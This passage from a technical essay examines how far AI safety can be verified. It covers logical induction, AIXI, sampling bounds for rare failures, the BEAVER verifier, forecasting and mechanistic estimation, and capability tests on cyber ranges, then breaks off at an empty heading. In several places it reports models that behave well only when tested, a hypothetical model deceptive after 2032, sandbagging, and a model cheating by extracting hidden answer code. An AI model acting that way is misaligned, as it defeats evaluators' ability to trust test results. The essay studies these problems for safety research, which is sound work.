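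Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this reasoning to many sentences at once. It guarantees that there are prices at which the big trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing. Neither kind of trade can make a profit. The algorithm closely approximates these prices by trying one list of fractions after another.

The daily gains allowed in step 4 add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, so the big trader never gains more than $1 in total. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies would do so too. The big trader holds a fixed fraction of that copy's position and loses at most $2 on everything else, so it would gain without limit, which contradicts the $1 limit.

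The search in step 4 makes the algorithm far too slow to use. With 100 sentences, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of truth values to check for each candidate list of prices, and there may be a vast number of candidates. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but do not specify it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They intend the algorithm as a theoretical ideal rather than for practical use.

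### What the prices converge to

The convergence theorem guarantees that for every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) approaches a limit as n grows. If the price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 forever, a trader that never held more than one share could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. That trader would exploit the market, so the price cannot behave this way. The same argument works for any other gap.

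If φ is a theorem, the limit is 1, for the same reason that "1 + 1 = 2" cannot stay at 50 cents. If the axioms refute φ, the limit is 0. If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. It can't be 0, because a trader could buy one share once the price fell below 50 cents, another once it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total and collect an unlimited number of shares, and since the axioms never refute φ, there would always be a plausible world in which all of them paid out.

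The limit therefore tracks what the axioms can prove, which is not always what is true. The program q in the previous section was safe, but the checker's axioms could not prove it. In a market based on those axioms, the price of "q is safe" approaches a limit below $1, possibly far below, and more computation won't correct this. A better design could not avoid the problem in general. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method with logically consistent limiting beliefs can approach certainty in every true statement of the form "for every x", and a safety claim has this form.

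The market does better on claims with a time limit. If a program never halts, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0, even if the axioms cannot prove that the program runs forever. The same holds for "this program deletes the backups within f(n) steps" if the program never deletes them. The market can therefore assign a high probability to a safe program behaving for longer than anyone could simulate it, without assigning a probability near 1 to it behaving forever.

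### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

A reasoner that merely waited for proofs would also converge on the right price for every theorem. Logical induction is more useful because its prices can be right much earlier. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be a sequence of theorems, and suppose an efficient program can write down φ_n when given n. Then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞,

however long the proofs are.

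Suppose an AI system generates programs from a template, and each one is provably safe, but the proof for the nth program appears only on day 2^n. For all large enough n, the market prices "the nth program is safe" above 99 cents by day n, long before the proof arrives. Otherwise, such sentences would keep appearing at 99 cents or less, and a trader could buy a share in one, wait for the proof, and repeat. It would gain at least a cent each time, so its profits would grow without limit.

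Often no efficient rule can predict which sentences in a sequence are true. Suppose the axioms prove or disprove every sentence, 98% are true, and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence with a different proportion. Then P_n(φ_n) approaches 0.98. A gatekeeper that has failed to find a proof needs this kind of estimate. It reflects how often similar programs turn out to be safe and accounts for any difference between them that an efficient program could exploit.

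The market's past record can be misleading, however. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in which sentences come in batches, each about ten times as large as the last. The sentences in a batch are either all true or all false, and nobody can efficiently predict which. The right price for each new sentence is 50 cents. But the latest batch outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so the market's past prices look far too low after a true batch and far too high after a false one. Programs written by one AI system could produce a record like this if they shared a hidden flaw.

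### Why no program can compute when a price has settled

Suppose a program could compute a modulus for the prices, a function m such that the price of φ stays within ε of its limit from day m(φ, ε) onwards. For any φ, we could compute n = m(φ, 1/4) and look up P_n(φ). If φ is provable, its price converges to 1, so P_n(φ) is at least 3/4. If φ is refutable, its price converges to 0, so P_n(φ) is at most 1/4. Let Sep be the program that does this and outputs "yes" if P_n(φ) is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Sep always finishes, and it separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones, though its output on sentences that are neither doesn't matter.

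No such program can exist, provided that the axioms are consistent and strong enough to verify the result of any finished computation. A sentence can refer to itself, much as q used its own code, so we can write a sentence χ that means "Sep outputs 'no' on χ". Sep finishes on χ, and the axioms can verify what it outputs:

- If the output is "no", then χ is true and the record of the computation proves it, so Sep should have output "yes".
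- If the output is "yes", then χ is false and the record refutes it, so Sep should have output "no".

Sep is wrong about χ either way, so m is not computable.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that no program can compute, for every theorem and every ε > 0, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. This holds even if the program may give any day for sentences that aren't theorems. If such a program existed, we could decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof of φ. The other would look for an ε for which φ's price is at or below 1 − ε on some day after the one the program gives. If φ isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems.

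A proof of φ guarantees that the price of φ converges to 1, but a gatekeeper that has the proof no longer needs the price. Without a proof, a price of 0.99 does not bound the limit, which may be higher or lower.

The market can estimate how stable its prices are. Since a program computes the prices, "the price of φ_n will stay within 5 cents of its day-n value until day 2^n" is a mathematical sentence, and the market assigns it a price too. If an efficient program generates the sentences φ_n and this prediction is true for every n, the prediction's price on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the gap between today's price and the market's expectation of a later price approaches zero, so the market can't keep forecasting a rise in its prices. But these estimates come from the same market and may not have settled either.

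### Salmon's objection to the long run

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market that meets the logical induction criterion still meets it if its prices on finitely many days are replaced with any others. The replacement changes what a trader can gain by only a limited amount, and the criterion rules out only unlimited gains. In their example, every price on day 23 becomes 0, but the prices could equally be nonsense for the first 10^100 days. A gatekeeper that knows only that a market meets the criterion therefore can't learn anything from today's price of "this program is safe".

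Philosophers of science had met this difficulty decades earlier. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach defended estimating a long-run frequency by the frequency observed so far. He argued that if the long-run frequency exists, this rule will eventually come as close to it as we like. Wesley Salmon, his former student, objected that infinitely many other rules have the same merit. One such rule is to estimate 90% for the first million observations, whatever they show, and to use the observed frequency after that. For any finite set of observations, every possible estimate is given by some convergent rule, so requiring convergence does not rule out any estimate.

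The theorems on timely learning provide a partial reply. A reasoner that prices every sentence at $0 until its proof appears and at $1 afterwards converges to the right price for every theorem, but it fails the logical induction criterion. Given a sequence of theorems φ_n with longer and longer proofs, it prices each new one at $0, and a trader can collect the shares for nothing. The criterion rules out making the same detectable mistake on new questions forever. This is a stronger condition than Reichenbach's argument required, but it still constrains only the long run. The market may misprice any finite number of the φ_n, and a supervisor will only ask a finite number of questions.

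The actual algorithm, with unaltered prices, guarantees a little more. The big trader holds 1/2^(k+b) of the position of trader k's copy with budget b. The big trader gains at most $1 overall and loses at most $2 on its other positions, so this copy can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This limits how many times a trader can profit from one kind of mistake, but not when the mistakes happen. The dollar limit is also far too large to be useful. For the thousandth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, it is about 6 × 10^301 dollars.

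Kevin Kelly, a philosopher who built on the work of Gold and Putnam, defends convergence as a standard for judging methods. In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), he classifies questions by the best kind of success any method could achieve on them. For some questions, a method can converge to the truth, but no method can also signal that it has done so. Kelly argues that we shouldn't fault a method for lacking a signal that no method could provide. He also argues that convergence is a demanding standard, because some sensible-looking rules about how to reason in the short run would stop a reasoner from ever reaching the truth.

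This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a method merely because it is correct only in the limit, but it doesn't help someone choose between two convergent methods that give different answers today. Kelly addressed that choice in later work by favouring methods that change their verdict as few times as the problem allows. For the halting problem, this means starting with "never halts". A method that starts with "halts" may have to switch to "never halts" if the program keeps running, and then switch back if it stops.

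A gatekeeper following the same principle would display "safe" until a violation appears. But a supervisor also has to consider the damage a program can do while the display is wrong, which the number of verdict changes doesn't measure.

### AIXI

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns and acts in an unknown environment. It considers every program that might be producing its observations and rewards, gives a program of length l a weight of 1/2^l, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Doing this exactly requires knowing which programs produce the observations seen so far. Some programs run forever without producing further output, so a computer can only approach the total weight of the matching programs from below, as with Specker's total.

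Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, described an algorithm that produces a series of trial actions converging on the correct one, but added that "one can never be sure whether one has already reached it". He also noted that the algorithm converges too slowly to be of direct practical use.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit-computable, so no algorithm is guaranteed to converge on its actions even with unlimited computation. They give two reasons. First, two actions may be exactly equally good, so the estimates of their values can keep overtaking each other and the procedure may never settle on one. Second, the original definition of expected reward counts only futures in which the environment keeps producing observations forever. Checking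 this is like checking whether a program answers every request, which no limit procedure can do for all programs. Hutter's 2000 paper gave the agent a finite lifespan, which removes the second problem but not the first.

Leike and Hutter remedy both problems by using a different definition of expected reward and accepting any action whose value is within some ε of the best. An agent can then keep its current action unless another one appears better by more than ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every switch is a real improvement, so the agent can switch only finitely many times because it has finitely many actions. The resulting agent is limit-computable. But it is still not computable, at least for some choices of the language in which AIXI's programs are written, so it has no computable modulus.

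Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. They equate this with having an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any moment to get a provisional answer. This requirement is weak because a limit-computable agent's choices may get worse for a long period before they get better, whereas people usually also expect an anytime algorithm's answers to improve with time.

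*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit-computable agent whose average shortfall from the best achievable reward tends to zero as it gains experience. That guarantee involves two limits, one in the computation of each action and one in the number of actions taken.

Hutter also proposed a computable substitute for AIXI that resembles proof-carrying code. It considers only policies up to a certain length and running time. Each policy must output an estimate of its future reward and come with a proof that this estimate is never too high. The estimates are therefore valid lower bounds, and the agent follows the policy with the highest one. The computing time doubles with every extra bit of permitted policy length. The time needed to check all candidate proofs beforehand grows similarly with the permitted proof length.

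### Agents that reason about each other

AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate, at least in a limited sense. Since AIXI is not computable, these may not include an environment that contains another AIXI. One solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that make random choices and may consult the same oracle. Given a program and a threshold p, it answers 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the program outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. In the remaining cases it may answer at random.

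The random answers prevent a paradox. If a program asks the oracle what the program itself will output and then does the opposite, any definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers 1 or 0 with equal probability. Something similar happens when the market prices a sentence about its own price. If the sentence for day n is "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents", the price approaches 80 cents, so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on.

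*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, at least for programs whose outputs are 0s and 1s. Because some of its answers are random, such an oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to programs with larger sets of possible outputs. An ordinary computer can therefore approximate agents that reason about other agents as capable as themselves. But no reflective oracle is computable, so these approximations have no computable modulus of convergence. An agent that relies on one may mispredict the other agents, and it has no general way to find out how much longer it needs to compute.

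## Sampling for rare failures

In most safety testing, a tester runs the system many times and counts the failures, without relying on proofs or ideal reasoners. If each run is an independent draw from the same distribution, the observed failure rate converges to the true one. The tester can work out the speed of convergence in advance, which isn't possible for the probabilities a logical inductor assigns.

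### No failures in n samples

Suppose a system fails with unknown probability p on each use, and a tester sees no failures in n independent samples. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate is above this bound, a clean run had less than a 5% chance of happening. The 95% is how often the method is right. Bayesian estimates can give a probability for p itself, but they also need a prior. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a report of no complications.

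For n = 10,000 the bound is 0.0003. A system that failed at that rate would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

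The upper bound on the failure rate falls only in proportion to the size of the test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) evaluated models on a million variants of grade-school maths problems, and gave an upper bound of 0.00053% wherever a model made no errors. The formula gives this bound, 5.3/n, when the chance is set at 0.5% instead of 5%. A model within that bound could still fail up to 5,300 times in a billion uses.

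The tester can easily calculate the necessary sample size beforehand. Showing that the failure rate is below ε takes 3/ε clean samples. If some samples fail, about 1.84/ε² samples are enough to put the observed rate within ε of the true rate with 95% probability, whatever the true rate is. The sample size is a modulus in a statistical sense, but it is too large for rare failures. For example, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion clean samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9.

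### A different distribution, or dependent samples

The bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before then may contain almost no inputs that look like 2032, so the failure rate can be tiny in testing and close to 100% later.

If no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k, and the bound becomes 3k/n. With k = 100 and 10,000 clean samples, the bound is 3%. But testers rarely know k, and no such k exists if deployment includes inputs the tests could never produce. A capable system may also recognise a test and behave well for that reason. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives this as a reason not to rely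 on running a highly intelligent system on many inputs.

The samples must also be independent. Suppose a tester collects 10,000 responses by running each of 100 random prompts 100 times, and 1% of all prompts make the model fail every time. There is a 37% chance that the 100 prompts include none of these. The tester would then see 10,000 clean responses and report an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, when the true rate is 1%. The effective sample size here is 100, which gives a bound of 3%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts and avoided this mistake by resampling whole prompts to calculate its confidence intervals.

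### Stopping when the result looks good

The 3/n bound also assumes that the tester chose n in advance, unless the first failure ends the test and the tester then reports no bound. Under that rule, the tester may stop a clean run at any point. The reported bound would be false only if the clean run were longer than about 3/p, where p is the true failure rate, and that has at most a 5% chance.

The trouble starts when the tester carries on after a failure. Suppose the aim is to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Any of these results would do:

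- 3,000 samples with no failures
- 4,750 samples with at most one
- 6,300 samples with at most two
- 7,760 samples with at most three

A system that fails exactly once in 1,000 uses on average has about a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. If the tester tries them in order and stops at the first success, the system's chance of passing rises to about 11%. If the tester can keep extending the list, the system is certain to pass eventually, because the failure count will fall far enough below its average. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) makes the general point that the usual approximate confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand.

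A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval for every sample size, and there is a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. The tester can therefore check the interval after every sample and stop for any reason, including the results so far, without losing control of the error rate (*Confidence Horizons*, 2026).

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a guarantee for all times at once is equivalent to a guarantee for every stopping rule. The first implies the second because an interval that misses the true value when the tester stops has missed it at some time. The converse follows from the rule "stop as soon as the interval misses the true value". A tester would need to know the true value to follow this rule, but it is still a stopping rule, so a guarantee for every stopping rule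 covers it. The chance that the interval ever misses is therefore at most 5%.

A simple way to build such a guarantee is to plan a series of checks and divide the permitted error among them, allowing 5%/(j(j + 1)) at check j. These amounts add up to 5% over an endless series. After a clean run, the bound at check j is ln(20j(j + 1))/n, which is 7.7/n at the tenth check instead of 3/n. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct intervals that are valid after every sample and whose widths shrink to zero. The tester can therefore stop at any time and keep the guarantee, though with some loss of precision.

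Some statistical problems allow no exact guarantee at any finite sample size. For these, the 2021 paper offers asymptotic confidence sequences, which are approximately valid once the sample is large enough. This again raises the question of how large the sample must be.

### Average harm with no upper limit

A failure rate can't exceed 1, but the harm from a single failure may have no known limit. If the average harm per use is finite, the average over n samples still converges to it as n grows. However, Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no method can produce a useful confidence interval for the average from a finite sample if it must work for every distribution with a finite average. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, covers the case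 relevant here, an upper bound on the average of a quantity that is never negative.

Suppose a method finds no harm in 10,000 samples and gives U as an upper bound on average harm. A system that causes harm of 10,000U in 1 use out of 5,000, and none otherwise, has an average harm of 2U. It has a 13.5% chance of producing 10,000 harmless samples, so the method's bound is wrong more than 5% of the time on this system. The same argument works for every finite U, so a method that is right at least 95% of the time on every system must give an infinite bound when it finds no harm. Taking more samples doesn't help, because some other system has rarer and larger harms.

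The same samples can show that average harm is high. If a tester counts every loss above $1 million as $1 million, the average cannot rise, so a lower confidence bound on this average is also a valid lower bound on the real one. Without further assumptions, then, sampling can show that average harm is above some level, but not that it is below one.

An upper bound on the average harm requires a limit on the harm a single use can cause. In *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, Romano and Wolf (2000) construct valid confidence intervals by assuming that the quantity lies in a known range. If no single use can cause more than $1 million of harm, 10,000 harmless samples give an upper bound of $300 on the average. The limit has to come from somewhere other than the samples, such as a cap on how much money the system can spend.

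### Adding up probabilities instead of sampling

A tester who has the model's weights can learn more from each run. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and sampling uses these probabilities only to draw one token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps the probabilities and uses them to compute bounds on P, the probability that the model's response to a given prompt will satisfy some property. An automatic checker decides whether a complete response satisfies the property.

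The method builds a tree that starts from the empty response, with a branch for each possible next token. The probability of reaching a node is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. The ends of the branches form the frontier, which has three parts with a total probability of 1:

- S, the probability of complete responses that satisfy the property
- V, the probability of complete responses that violate it
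- U, the probability of everything unresolved, mostly responses that are still incomplete

The unresolved branches might all turn out to satisfy the property, or none of them might. So

lower bound = S, upper bound = S + U = 1 − V.

If responses with a total probability of 0.55 satisfy the property, 0.25 violate it and 0.20 remain unresolved, then P, the probability that a response satisfies the property, is between 0.55 and 0.75.

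At each step BEAVER takes the unresolved branch with the highest probability. If the response is complete, the checker classifies it. If it is incomplete, one run of the model (a forward pass) gives the probabilities of all its continuations. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files by writing a command. A response violates the property if it contains `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. The first forward pass gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15 and `rm` 0.12, and three less likely options share the rest. BEAVER follows `ls` first, and by the fifth step it has found two acceptable responses with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.18, which raise the lower bound to 0.48. It stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, here 0.08. After eight forward passes, P is between 0.58 and 0.91.

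These bounds are sound at every step, since classifying a response can only raise the lower bound or reduce the upper one, and extending a branch changes neither. The gap between them is U, so the tester always knows how far the answer could still move. If we bounded Specker's total the same way, counting every program that hasn't halted yet as unresolved, the gap would never close, because programs that run forever would stay unresolved. BEAVER avoids this by limiting response length, so every branch ends.

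Closing the gap completely is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10^165 responses of 32 tokens. It takes far less computation to reach a tolerance ε, where no unresolved branch has a probability above ε. At any given length, fewer than 1/ε incomplete responses can have a probability above ε, so reaching a tolerance of 0.001 for 32-token responses takes fewer than 32,000 forward passes. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one branch per forward pass can reach the tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. But many branches below the tolerance can still add up to a large gap, such as the 0.33 in the toy example.

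### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each. The possible failures were leaking email addresses from a public collection of Enron emails, writing insecure C or C++ code, and continuing a sentence in a toxic way. Most prompts included instructions pressing the model to comply. A prompt counted as "risky" if the upper bound on the chance of an acceptable response was below 90%, "safe" if the lower bound was at least 90%, and "open" otherwise.

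The baseline verifier samples complete responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also sound.

| Task | Longest response | Prompts certified risky, relative to sampling | Forward passes, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | about the same | 13 times fewer |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 1.2 times more | 1.5 times fewer |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 7.6 times more | 4.4 times fewer |

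The factor of 7.6 measures BEAVER's advantage over the sampling verifier, not over ordinary statistical testing. A repeated response adds nothing to the sampling verifier's proof and an unlikely one adds very little, so it has trouble proving anything when the probability is spread over many wordings. A statistical test only needs to count violations. The budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough for at least 78 responses, and 14 violations among 78 would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is above 10%. On average, toxic responses made up at least 68% of the response probability for Gemma-3-12B, so such a test would probably catch most of that model's risky prompts. BEAVER's advantage over the test is that its verdicts don't carry a 5% risk of error.

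Many prompts stayed open, including 120 to 161 of the 300 insecure-code prompts, depending on the model. For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowered this number from 176 to 99, but raised the average number of forward passes from about 220 to 6,100. Safe prompts can be especially hard to certify because a refusal can be worded in so many ways. In a separate test of a reasoning model on toxic prompts, 301 of its chains of reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify as safe only one of the answers that followed.

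The guarantee covers one prompt, one checker and one way of sampling from the model, up to the maximum response length. To generalize to other prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts as a random sample. They conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the email task are risky for every model. The conditions on distribution, independence and sample size then apply to the prompts.

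BEAVER is not yet suited to rare failures. A prompt counted as "safe" may still produce a violation 10% of the time, and showing that a violation has a probability below one in a million would require a gap between the upper and lower bounds smaller than that. The implementation also drops unlikely tokens to save time and memory, and adds their probability to the upper bound. This alone left an average gap of about 2% on the code and toxicity tasks.

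### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Concentrating samples where failures are likely can also be more efficient than plain sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal activity to identify partial responses that seem to be heading for a failure, and periodically shift more of the sampling to them. This helps if that activity predicts the failure. If it doesn't, most runs will miss the failure, as they would with plain sampling.

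Jones and colleagues go further and forecast failures that are absent from the test. They start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model's response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. For a specific harmful output, one forward pass gives this probability even when it is far too small to show up in samples. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that among high-scoring queries

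log(fraction of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the fraction to 1/n gives a forecast score of −(log n + b)/a for the worst of n queries. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4, the line predicts 10^−2 for the worst of 10,000 and 10^−1 for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore show no failures and still provide evidence of a serious problem at larger numbers of queries.

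They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst case among 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried, only 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the misses must have been much larger. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

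This method replaces the missing samples with the assumption that the line stays straight beyond the data. One theoretical reason to expect this is that, under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a distribution approach one of three standard shapes, one of which gives a straight line. But this result describes the limit, so a tester can't use it to determine whether the top ten of 1,000 queries are extreme enough. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody could check that in the same way.

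The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries and that attackers don't adapt. If a model misbehaves only from 2032 onward, its ten highest scores in testing could still be unremarkable.

### Estimates without samples

Another approach is to work out the failure probability from the model's internal structure. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which a failure occurs only if three independent conditions all hold. If each holds about once in a million inputs, the failure has a probability of 10^−18, and observing it would take about 10^18 samples. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total. This method needs fewer samples because it assumes the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is 10^−6, a trillion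 times higher than the estimate.

The centre, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, conjectures that this can be done in general. Its matching sampling principle holds that for any computation with a random input, some method of reasoning about the computation's structure estimates the average output at least as well as sampling. The centre calls such methods mechanistic.

The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/N after N samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The centre had also conjectured that some mechanistic method always does strictly better than sampling by keeping the corresponding sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports methods with a finite sum for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. It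 also reports that an internal OpenAI model found and proved a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic method match sampling, remains a conjecture.

The best results so far for neural networks concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which repeatedly multiply by a matrix of weights and apply a fixed function to each number in the result. Its algorithm describes the whole distribution of inputs by its cumulants instead of running individual inputs through the network. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm computes how each layer changes the cumulants, dropping those above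 a chosen order, until it reaches the output.

For a network of width w and fixed depth, they prove that the method can reach a given small average error about w times faster than sampling, once w is large enough. In experiments at width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

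They also estimated the probability of rare events, in which an output exceeds a threshold. When the true probability p is below 1/N, the typical error of N samples is √(p/N), which is larger than p, so guessing zero would be more accurate. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the mechanistic estimate had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N. It still beat the other methods they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

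The proof applies to wide networks with random, independent weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. It covers the average error over many such networks, so it gives no sound bound on the error for a particular network. Training also gives the weights structure that random weights lack. This may be why, when Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked slightly worse than ordinary training.

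Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and training to the steps that follow. According to the centre's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, handling trained models will require ways to identify structure as training adds it to the weights, and to deal with realistic inputs such as the messages ChatGPT receives. Someone also has to define the behaviour to look for. When the centre announced its estimation contest in June 2026, it wrote that good methods of this kind are hard to design even for tiny trained networks.

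## Tests of what a model can do

Developers sometimes argue that an AI system is safe because it cannot cause a particular harm. The evidence for such arguments comes from capability tests, in which evaluators give the system a task and see whether it succeeds. In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a template for arguments of this kind about offensive cyber capabilities.

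These tests are one-sided. Write C(b, h) for the statement that the model completes the task within b tokens using setup h, which covers its tools, its instructions and the number of attempts. Then

the model is capable if and only if C(b, h) is true for some b and some h.

A single success shows that a model can do a task. Failures never rule this out, because a larger budget, another attempt or better tools might still lead to a success. An evaluator who reports "not capable" may therefore have to withdraw the verdict at any time, like someone who guesses that a running program will never halt.

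A success doesn't show that a model can do a task if the model cheated. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. A single success may also be luck. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five attempts.

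A model may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. In one game from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game with two settings changed. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed its history when it grew too long. Models may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

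### Performance against token budget

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests of models on self-contained cybersecurity tasks with higher token limits than usual. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, counting both input and output. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the highest limit cost about $10.

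AISI tests longer operations on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. AISI counts the steps completed, so even a failed run provides some information.

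Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per run, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range on a budget below 30 million tokens, so anyone testing with a limit of 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

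Whether performance levelled off depended on the model. In April, AISI wrote that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably have continued to. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on the range, including a newer version of Mythos Preview, and found that three were still improving at the limit. The newer Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average, though short of all 32 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had also levelled off, apparently because it was not capable of more.

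They count a curve as flat if it rises by less than 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of the budget, equivalent to a rate of 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run raises the average by 0.6 points. A flat curve therefore means that none of the five runs completed another step between 50 million and 100 million tokens, which is limited evidence about what would happen at 200 million.

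A curve can also be flat for one use of compute but rise for another. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, the scores of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. But when they divided the 10 million tokens among ten attempts, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the share solved rose from 50% to 78%. To use this gain in practice, someone would have to recognise the good answer among the ten.

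### A larger budget or a newer model

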